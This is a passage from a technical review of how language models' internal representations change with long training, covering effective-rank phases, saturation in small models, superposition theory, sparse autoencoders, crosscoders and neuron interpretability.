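Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured both quantities in checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 (1B and 7B). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts, took the last layer's vector at the final token of each text, and computed the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases.

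In the first phase, which coincided with learning-rate warmup, the vectors collapsed onto a few dominant directions. Models at this stage wrote repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. For example, after 1,000 steps, OLMo 2 7B continued one opening sentence with "The sky was a dark, dark, dark" and kept repeating "dark".

The effective rank then grew two- to threefold. As it grew, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those made from simple counts of word sequences in the training text. Li and colleagues measured this with a program that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89% of those stretches were at most five tokens long. The correlation between the program's probabilities and the models' peaked late in the expansion.

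In the third phase, variance concentrated in the dominant directions again and the effective rank fell. The correlation with the counting program levelled off or dropped slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, kept improving, as it had since the expansion.

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and long-range dependencies during compression. The claim about long-range dependencies is less certain. TriviaQA questions are short, and a model that answers them without a supporting document depends heavily on stored facts, so the jump in TriviaQA accuracy could reflect more knowledge rather than better use of distant text. Li and colleagues also report strong negative correlations between SciQ accuracy and effective rank, from −0.64 to −0.89 in the Pythia models. But these correlations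 compare checkpoints from the same run, and two quantities that both change with training time will often correlate even if neither affects the other. The paper describes its findings as primarily correlational.

In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a model trained on 109 billion tokens also went through expansion and compression, but its layers made the transition at different times.

### Which phases lie past the compute-optimal point

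The collapse ends very early. The OLMo 2 7B checkpoint that produced the repetitive text had been trained on about 5 billion tokens, or 0.7 per parameter. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found an abrupt change at a similar point in Pythia 1.4B. They tracked, from layer to layer, how many directions the vectors vary in within a document and how well the vectors distinguish one document from another. Between steps 256 and 512, or 0.4 to 0.8 tokens per parameter, the deep layers moved almost entirely into the range typical of finished models.

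Li and colleagues plot the later phase boundaries without listing their token counts, but the length of the runs gives upper bounds. Pythia 12B went through all three phases in 300 billion tokens, so its compression began before 25 tokens per parameter, around or below the compute-optimal ratio. If the smaller Pythia models began compressing after a similar number of tokens, they did so at much higher tokens-per-parameter ratios.

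| Model | Point in training | Tokens | Tokens per parameter (D/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Abrupt change in the deep layers | 0.5B to 1.1B | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Still in the collapse phase | 5B | 0.7 |
| Pythia 12B | End of training, with compression under way | 300B | 25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | End of the main run | 4T | 570 |
| OLMo 2 1B | End of the main run | 4T | 4,000 |

OLMo 2 7B reached 20 tokens per parameter after 140 billion tokens, so more than 96% of its run lies past the compute-optimal point. Li and colleagues note that its representations may go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in this run. They also found that effective rank increased with more pretraining across the OLMo 2 1B checkpoints they fine-tuned, so a heavily overtrained model does not necessarily have compressed representations.

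*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different measure, the amount of information that a model's vectors carry about its input and output. By this measure, OLMo 2 7B's representations expanded and then slowly compressed for most of training. The 1-billion-parameter model behaved very differently, even though it was trained on more tokens per parameter, which suggests that compression depends on model size as well as on the length of training.

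The fine-tuning results complicate the link to catastrophic overtraining, because longer pretraining made the models more sensitive to the fine-tuning data without making them clearly worse assistants. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints on one of two conversation datasets, Anthropic-HH or AlpacaFarm, and had a language model compare the resulting assistants. With longer pretraining, the share of comparisons that the Anthropic-HH version won against the AlpacaFarm version fell from 14% to 9%, so the choice of dataset mattered more. But among the Anthropic-HH versions, those from late checkpoints did about as well as the one from the final checkpoint.

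Training after pretraining can also raise or lower the effective rank. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning and preference tuning raised it, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. A released chat model's effective rank is therefore weak evidence of how long its pretraining lasted.

### Why the effective rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model. It turns each input into a vector with d entries, multiplies that vector by an output matrix and converts the result into probabilities. During training, each singular value σᵢ of the vectors changes at a rate of

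$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=\eta\,g_i\,\sigma_i$$

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures how strongly the remaining prediction errors push along direction i. Common tokens produce most of the early errors, so the model learns them first and its vectors spread out. When it later learns rare tokens, it has no unused dimensions left and has to reuse existing directions, mostly the strongest.

The factor σᵢ makes strong directions grow faster, but that alone doesn't lower the effective rank. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage and their shares of the total wouldn't change. Compression also requires the errors to produce a larger gᵢ along the dominant directions.

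The compression disappeared when Li and colleagues made all tokens equally common, gave the model about as many dimensions as tokens, or replaced the usual loss with squared error. Real language models have skewed token frequencies and far more tokens than dimensions, so the explanation is plausible. But a linear model with a few tokens can't show when compression should start in a transformer.

The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause, since the rate was falling during most of the Pythia and OLMo 2 runs. Li and colleagues didn't vary the schedule.

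### Saturation in small models

Unlike most overtrained models, small Pythia models get worse late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that the loss of models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training, even on text from the training dataset, which they call saturation. Between its best and final checkpoints, Pythia 160M dropped from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ and from 40.3% to 38.0% on LAMBADA. It was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Llama 3 8B.

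Godey and colleagues linked the decline to the output matrix, which converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the small models, the singular values of this matrix gradually evened out until they were almost equal, which raised its effective rank towards the maximum. Then, at roughly the time performance fell, the largest singular value rose suddenly relative to the rest and the effective rank collapsed. The last layer's vectors also began to point in similar directions, though only in models with up to 160 million parameters.

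Godey and colleagues attributed this to the softmax bottleneck. If a model's vectors have d entries, the table of its scores for every context and token has a rank of at most d. Natural language seems to need a higher rank than small models can provide. When they restricted the rank of the output matrix in several pretrained models and retrained that matrix, predictions got noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. Pythia 160M's vectors have only 768 entries. Llama 3 8B's have 4,096, so this bottleneck shouldn't affect that model much.

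But the bottleneck is there from the first training step, so while it can explain why a small model stops improving, it can't explain why the model later gets worse with the same number of channels.

### Effective rank under different training settings

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the link by training 108 OLMo-style models with at most 768 channels. The models had 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens, so all of them had more than 100 training tokens per parameter.

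Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a copy of Pythia 14M whose only architectural difference was that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran in sequence instead of in parallel. Pythia 14M's loss rose late in training as the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply, but neither happened in the copy. When they trained the copy on only 8 billion tokens with small batches, its effective rank became much lower, but its loss still didn't rise.

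Low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also call it unnecessary, but this comparison doesn't show that, because it includes no model that saturated while its effective rank stayed high. The speed of the collapse may matter, since it was abrupt in Pythia and gradual in the copy. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's side-by-side blocks contribute to the problem.

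Across the 108 models, the effective rank of the output matrix followed the training settings more closely than it followed performance.

| Change in training | Effective rank of the output matrix | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, same number of tokens | Rises | Improves, then gets worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Depends on model size |
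| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0 to 1% | Rises | Gets worse |
| More tokens, with larger batches | Rises | Improves |

Kulkarni and colleagues found that effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5. Across all their models, the correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, but after they controlled for the training settings, it was −0.13 and not statistically significant.

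In the last row of the table, the effective rank rises with longer training, but the extra tokens may have contributed nothing to the increase. To limit the number of steps, Kulkarni and colleagues increased the batch size from 32 to 512 sequences as they went from 8 to 128 billion tokens, and larger batches raise the effective rank by themselves.

The batch-size result is also confounded by the number of updates. Training on 8 billion tokens with a batch 16 times as large takes about 7,600 updates instead of 122,000. Randomly initialized matrices have a high effective rank, so the large-batch models may have a higher effective rank because they moved less far from their starting point.

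Low effective rank did coincide with quantization damage in the smallest models. Models with 4 million parameters and weak weight decay performed well at full precision despite a very low effective rank, but GPTQ damaged them severely. This agrees with Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay reduces quantization damage. Stronger weight decay could cause both the higher effective rank and the smaller damage.

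These results concern the output matrix, whereas Li and colleagues measured the last layer's vectors. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the two don't track each other. The vectors' effective rank varied much less between models than the matrix's did, and it showed no consistent trend with the token budget. If anything, it was higher when the learning rate fell closer to zero, so learning-rate decay doesn't seem to cause compression, at least in models this small. The study compared finished models, so each may still have gone through the three phases during training.

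### What effective rank says about features

Interpretability researchers often describe an activation vector as a sum of features, each with its own direction. If m features fully account for a set of vectors, those vectors span at most m dimensions, so their effective rank is at most m. An effective rank of 300 therefore implies at least 300 features.

Effective rank sets no upper limit on the number of features a model stores, because superposition allows a model to store more features than it has dimensions. If three features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and one of them is active at a time, each equally often and equally strongly, the effective rank is 2. It is still 2 with a hundred evenly spaced features.

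The effective rank can also change while the features stay the same. Two independent, perpendicular features with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. If one becomes three times as strong, its variance rises ninefold and the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, falls to 1.4. A few channels with very large activations can lower it in the same way.

A rare feature, active on one token in 10,000, would appear in only one or two of the 15,000 vectors that Li and colleagues collected per checkpoint. The model could therefore gain or lose thousands of such features with little effect on the measurement.

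For some tasks, the directions with the most variance aren't the ones that matter most. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10 directions from OLMo 2 7B's vectors, accuracy on SciQ barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those 10, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of what the model needed for the task was in directions with little variance, so a falling effective rank doesn't show whether a model has lost features, kept them all or gained more.

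## Whether longer training packs more features into the same dimensions

Several explanations for the fragility of overtrained models assume that long training packs more into the same weights. Superposition makes this idea more precise. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, where each feature represents one property of the input, such as being in French. If a model keeps learning features for trillions of tokens while its width stays the same, the overlap should grow. Experiments on small artificial networks show why a model might let its features overlap, but the evidence from language models is thin, and some results suggest the opposite.

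### Two meanings of "feature density"

Researchers use "feature density" to mean either features per dimension, which is the number of features divided by the width of the layer, or firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The claim about long training concerns features per dimension.

Features per dimension and average firing frequency can move in opposite directions. Suppose a layer with 1,000 channels has 2,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens. It has two features per dimension, and about 20 are active at a time. If the model then learns another 2,000 features, each active on 0.01% of tokens, features per dimension doubles to four, average firing frequency falls by about half to 0.5%, and the number active at a time barely changes, from 20 to 20.2. Reports that density rose or fell after long training are therefore hard to interpret unless they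 define density.

### How features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to inspect completely. It squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to restore the original:

$$h = Wx,\qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, b is a list of learned offsets, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

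*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the trade-off with three features in two dimensions. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½. With zero offsets and only the first feature active, the network computes (1, −½, −½), which ReLU turns into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). Activating more features produces errors called interference. When the first two are active, the network computes (½, ½, −1) and returns both at half strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and it returns zero for all three.

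If each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, sharing has an expected squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always treating the third as off has an expected squared error of p.

| Probability that a feature is on | Error if one feature is dropped | Error if all three share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.072 |
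| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00015 |

Two features that share dimensions interfere only when both are active. If each is active with probability p, the loss from interference scales with p², while the loss from dropping a feature scales with p. When features are rare, sharing dimensions therefore adds much less loss than dropping a feature.

### The case for more overlap after longer training

The hypothesis is that a model learns common features first, then learns rare ones as longer training gives it enough examples of them. Because its width is fixed, it would have to store the added features with more overlap. This assumes that the model still lacks useful features, that it has no spare dimensions for them, and that adding rare features lowers the loss more than storing common ones with less overlap.

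Overtrained models probably still lack useful features, since their loss was still falling when training stopped, but more of the same text may not supply them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) confirms that models learn more frequent tasks first. It also tests the effect of spacing by inserting N examples of a task every N batches, which changes the gap between groups of examples but not the task's overall frequency. The model did worse on the task as the gap widened. The proposed explanation is that updates from frequent tasks undo what a small model has learned about a rare task before the next example arrives. Longer training on the same mixture of text does not change the spacing, so a small model could keep learning and forgetting a rare task for trillions of tokens without ever gaining the feature.

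The assumption about the loss holds in the simplest case, where two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The common feature is on with probability p₁ and the rare one with probability p₂. Dropping the rare feature adds p₂ to the expected loss. Sharing fails only when both features are on, and the network then misses both, which adds 2p₁p₂. Sharing is therefore better whenever p₁ is below one half, however rare the other feature is. But the benefit is p₂(1 − 2p₁), which becomes tiny as p₂ shrinks, so a model might need a very long training run to learn the rare feature.

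The number of features a network can pack into the same dimensions is limited, at least in toy models. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a similar network with 32 features and eight dimensions, making each feature 10% less important than the one before. The network stored the 22 most important features, or 2.75 per dimension, and dropped the other ten.

Another of Bal's experiments goes directly against the hypothesis. A network with 20 features and 20 dimensions has enough room to represent every feature without overlap. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still seemed to be in superposition when each was zero 95% of the time, and 82% when each was zero 99% of the time. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. The network had been slow to separate rare features because they appear in few batches.

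Longer training can thus add features, which increases overlap, and also remove accidental overlap between existing features. The toy network had enough room to remove all of its accidental overlap, but a language model may not. Both processes could still happen at the same time in a language model, and the theory doesn't predict which should dominate after a trillion tokens.

### Dimensions may not be what runs out

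If a language model has more features than channels, it has no free dimensions in the strict sense. What matters is how much harm one more feature does. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. When k other features are active, each with strength 1, they disturb the reading of a given feature by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

With the 4,096 channels of Llama 3 8B and 100 active features, the disturbance is 0.156. Suppose the model then learns a million more features, each active on one token in a million. On average, this adds one active feature per token and raises the disturbance to 0.157, so the 244 extra features per dimension would have little effect on the model.

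This estimate is optimistic, because real features don't point in random directions and rare ones often occur together. A chemistry paper might activate hundreds of features that are inactive on other text. But worst-case results lead to a similar conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe a bound on the width needed to read every feature with one fixed linear map, whichever k features are active. It grows roughly as k² log d, where d is the number of possible features. Going from 100,000 to 10 million possible features multiplies the required width by 1.4, while doubling the number active at once multiplies it by about four.

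A network has to compute its features as well as store their values. A 2024 result by Adler and Shavit, summarised by Shi and colleagues, separates the requirements for each. Suppose a network starts with a set of on/off features, only a few of which are on at a time, and computes d′ new ones, each of which is on when a particular pair of the old ones is on. Representing the new features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d′. A network that can compute any such list of features, in any order, needs at least on the order of d′ log d′ bits in its parameters. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the number of features a network of width m can compute therefore grows no faster than m²/log m.

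The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every list of that kind, so it isn't a maximum for any particular model. But it suggests that a model would run out of parameters long before it ran out of nearly perpendicular directions. As a crude illustration, if every feature needed one vector of 4,096 weights to detect it and another to write it to the residual stream, 8 billion parameters would be enough for about a million features, or about 240 per dimension. Features can share weights, so the real limit could be higher.

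### Capacity in bits

Estimates of how much a language model can store range from about 2 bits per parameter for facts to about 3.6 for memorized data. At those rates, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 2 to 3.6 gigabytes.

Llama 3 8B's training text contains far more than that. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.02 nats for such a model, so each token carries about 2.9 bits the model can't predict. Over 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 44 trillion bits, about 1,500 times the higher capacity estimate.

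| | 160 billion tokens (D/N of 20) | 15 trillion tokens (D/N of 1,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable content of the text | 0.5 trillion bits | 44 trillion bits |
| The same, as a multiple of 29 billion bits | 17 | 1,500 |
| Capacity per training token | 0.18 bits | 0.002 bits |

Even a compute-optimal model can keep only part of the information in its training data, so the shortage of capacity doesn't begin with overtraining. At 3 bits per token, a model that did nothing but memorize would be full after about 1.2 tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal ratio.

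Storing most of the unpredictable content wouldn't help a model predict new text. These estimates measure how much a network can hold when researchers set out to fill it, so they can't show whether a model has used up its capacity on content that does help. They also don't convert into a number of features, since a model might need a few bits for one feature and thousands for another. A model at capacity could still gain features by storing old ones in fewer bits or by forgetting memorized passages.

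### Following features through training

In a real language model nobody knows the features in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b),\qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each dictionary vector dᵢ is a candidate feature, and zᵢ is how active it is. Training the dictionary minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ. The penalty keeps most of the zᵢ at zero.

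Separate autoencoders for an early and a late checkpoint would produce two unrelated dictionaries. A crosscoder avoids this by using one list of features for several checkpoints. Each checkpoint c has its own encoder and decoder weights:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{enc}x_c + b\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{dec}f + b^c$$

If a feature's decoder vector is long for the late checkpoint and close to zero for the early one, the model acquired the feature between the two checkpoints.

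*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied this method to the middle layers of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. It tested grammatical agreement, for instance whether a model gives "the boys run" a higher probability than "the boys runs". It compared checkpoints from near where accuracy or activations changed most.

| Model | Checkpoints (training tokens) | D/N | Accuracy levels off after |
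|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.1, 1, 4, 290 | 4B |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | 2, 4, 33, 3,000 | 33B |
| BLOOM 1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | 0.6, 6, 55, 340 | 55B |

Researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia, a detector for the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The shares were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 for a detector for prepositions, and 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 for a detector for nouns made from verbs, such as "reaction". Accuracy was already above 90% at 4 billion tokens, but the model kept replacing detectors for particular strings with detectors for grammatical classes.

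Pythia's last interval, from 4 to 290 tokens per parameter, includes the compute-optimal ratio, so some or all of this change could have come before overtraining began. OLMo-1B is better evidence because its interval from 33 to 3,000 tokens per parameter lies entirely beyond that ratio. Abstract detectors kept appearing during that interval, including one for plural nouns that describe people by job or skill. The learning rate was also lower by the end, so the extra tokens may not be the only cause.

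Longer training can make features more abstract without increasing their number. At 6 billion tokens, the multilingual model BLOOM had a feature that detected main verbs only in English. Later it had features that worked across several languages. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language and found that the overlap between languages dipped at 55 billion tokens but was much higher at 341 billion, mainly for languages written in the Latin script. If one shared feature replaces five separate ones, the model needs fewer directions to perform the same functions.

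The study can't show whether the total rose or fell, because it examined the features that matter most for agreement, one of the most common patterns in any text, while the hypothesis is about rare features. Bayazit and colleagues also note that labelling features by hand is partly subjective and that their importance estimates rely on gradients, which don't guarantee that a feature plays a causal role.

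### Superposition and the scaling laws

Liu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, link overlap to the loss using a toy model that represents nearly all of its features, with heavy overlap. The average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m, where m is the model's width, so they argue that the loss caused by interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. Across a set of open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

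A loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, roughly fits the Chinchilla law. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so the loss is proportional to N^(−1/3), which is close to the refitted exponent of 0.348. On this reading, interference between features accounts for the part of the loss that depends on model size, and that part doesn't change with the number of training tokens. Features would therefore already overlap substantially in a normally trained model, and the theory doesn't require the overlap to increase with longer training.

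The match between exponents is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar number. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and looked for overlap in the output matrix, so they didn't show that interference sets the loss in the rest of the network. The prediction also changes if feature frequencies follow a steep enough power law. The loss exponent in the toy model then approaches 2(α − 1), where α is the exponent of that power law. Measured token frequencies have an α near 1, where the simpler prediction is supposed to hold.

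### A measure of features per neuron

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to measure superposition without knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer with n neurons, compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi = \frac{F}{n}$$

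This is the formula for effective rank, applied to dictionary entries instead of singular values. Five equally used features in two neurons give ψ = 2.5. If their shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, F falls from 5 to 3.5 and ψ falls to 1.8.

In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. Bereska and colleagues also tracked it through grokking, in which a small network first memorizes the answers to an arithmetic-like task and then, after many more passes over the same examples, suddenly learns the rule. The effective number of features dropped sharply at that point. Here too, longer training led to fewer features, though a language model that sees most of its text once is in a very different situation.

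The measure counts each feature according to its share of the activation, so rare features add little to it. If a model with 1,000 equally used features gains 1,000 rare ones that together account for 1% of the activation, its number of features doubles but F rises by only 6%. If long training mostly adds rare features, ψ could therefore stay almost flat while the number of features per dimension rose.

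### Why counting dictionary entries doesn't settle it

One could instead train a sparse autoencoder on an early and a late checkpoint and count the features in each. But the count depends heavily on the autoencoder, whose dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 entries for layers that have 2,048 channels in Pythia 1B, so there were eight entries per dimension before the autoencoder was trained. A larger dictionary may also split one of the model's features into several narrower ones.

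Some dictionary entries also never activate. One could subtract these dead features, but their number depends on how well the dictionary was trained and on what the model contains. In the crosscoders, more features were dead when the checkpoints were further apart in training. A drop in live features over a long interval could therefore come from the method rather than from a change in the model.

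The features these methods find also depend on the random seed. Shi and colleagues list this instability among the methods' known failures, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

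The problem was large in Bal's toy network, even though the true answer was known. The network stored 22 features well in eight dimensions. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 dictionary entries on the network's activations, with a fixed number of entries active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if some entry's vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

| Entries allowed to be active | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
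|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The autoencoder with the best reconstruction found almost none of the true features. Even a vector that matches a feature's true direction may fail to detect that feature. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 matching entries never activated when their feature was present, and in a degraded one, 17 never did. Superposition caused the failures in the well-trained autoencoder, because two features that point in opposite directions are hard for such an encoder to distinguish.

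Bereska and colleagues found that their measure stabilizes as the dictionary grows if the penalty on activity is chosen well, so weighting by activation avoids part of the problem. But the right penalty might differ between a checkpoint at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 2,000, and researchers can't easily check whether they have chosen the right one without a list of the true features.

### Neurons with one main job

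Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames.

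The figures for language models come from two very different networks, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's attempt in 2023 had made sense of only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The essay quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a post on the blog thezvi, gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones.

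GPT-2 XL had far less training text for its size than Qwen3-32B. It has 1.5 billion parameters and its training text contained roughly 10 billion tokens, which is fewer than ten distinct tokens per parameter. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-8B, it had about 1,100 tokens per parameter, more than half the ratio for Llama 3 8B. So the more heavily trained model looks cleaner, the opposite of what we would expect if long training forced unrelated features into the same neurons.

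The comparison is too loose to be strong evidence. Qwen3-32B is about twenty times larger, and size alone might make each neuron more specialized. The units also differ. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean on both. IBTimes UK's article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to mix concepts. This objection is serious because a broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples.

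Other work broadly supports this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

Clean neurons don't rule out superposition, because it could move to the residual stream. Every feed-forward neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. If 70% of the neurons have distinct meanings, the model's layers together write about 134 meanings per dimension. Many neurons probably duplicate one another, and not every meaning has to survive to the last layer,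 but the vectors must still overlap a great deal. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that nothing about the residual stream encourages features to line up with individual dimensions. The hypothesis about overtraining fits the residual stream more naturally than it fits the neurons.

Cammarata's essay suggests a different effect that further training might have. It describes neurons that grow offshoots, such as one that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A model that learns this way would represent a rare new concept as an offshoot of a related old one. Features would overlap more, but the overlapping features would resemble each other, so confusing them would usually do little harm.

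### Measuring superposition at different D/N

None of these results compares features per dimension in language models with the same architecture but very different amounts of training. Bayazit and colleagues used such checkpoints, but studied which features matter for a task rather than how many there are or how much they overlap. Published dictionaries such as Llama Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, can't provide this comparison alone, because Meta hasn't released a lightly trained version of that model.

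The 160-million-parameter cooldown models of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues would suit a small-scale test. They range from 75 to 625 tokens per parameter, with the same architecture and text and a full learning-rate decay for each. A researcher could list common and rare properties of text and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read each one from the activations, instead of counting dictionary entries. If the hypothesis is right, the longer-trained models would represent more of the rare properties, and the probes for common properties would pick up more interference from the rare ones.

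The choice of probe would matter. When two rare features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, a linear probe can explain at most half of the variance of either, while a probe with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. A researcher using only linear probes could therefore mistake tightly packed features for missing ones. This error would be most common in the models where the hypothesis predicts the most packing.

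## Which interpretability findings carry over to overtrained models

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's weights and activations produce its output. A sceptic could argue that many of their findings don't apply to the models people actually use. The argument has three premises:

- Much of the research used models trained near the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter (D/N).
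- A model's internals keep changing long after that point.
- Those changes affect the things the research describes.

If all three premises are true, findings from lightly trained models may not hold in heavily trained ones such as Llama 3 8B. There is good evidence that internals keep changing. In Pythia 410M, the gap between the three largest channels at the sink token and the rest widened until training ended. In OLMo-1B, more abstract grammatical features appeared between 33 and 3,000 tokens per parameter. The other two premises are only partly true.

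### How heavily trained the studied models were

Much interpretability work already uses overtrained models. Researchers found one of the best-known mechanisms, described below, in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. OpenAI trained it with more than one pass over about 10 billion tokens of text, or about 80 distinct tokens per parameter. In the Pythia family, the ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N) falls as model size rises, so the largest models are roughly compute-optimal and the smallest are overtrained. Many recent studies use Gemma 2, Llama 3 or Qwen3, which are all heavily overtrained.

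D/N may also be the wrong measure, so the table includes total tokens and the loss predicted by the refitted Chinchilla law. These predictions are rough because the models' training text and tokenizers differ.

| Model | D/N | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1,900 | 300B | 2.63 |
| Pythia 12B | 25 | 300B | 2.10 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,000 | 4T | 2.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 15T | 2.02 |

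Pythia 160M has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N) as Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on a fiftieth as many tokens and predicts text much worse. Pythia 12B is the closest of the three to Llama 3 8B in predicted loss, although its ratio is barely past compute-optimal.

The best measure probably depends on the finding. D/N is the relevant measure for a claim that features crowd together in a model of fixed size. Total tokens or training steps are more relevant to a claim that a mechanism needs a certain amount of training to form. If a mechanism develops along with the ability to do a task, a model's loss may be the best guide to whether the mechanism is present.

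### Whether a circuit survives further training

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. One circuit in GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

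In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed this task and three other simple ones through the Pythia checkpoints. They extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each time looking for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

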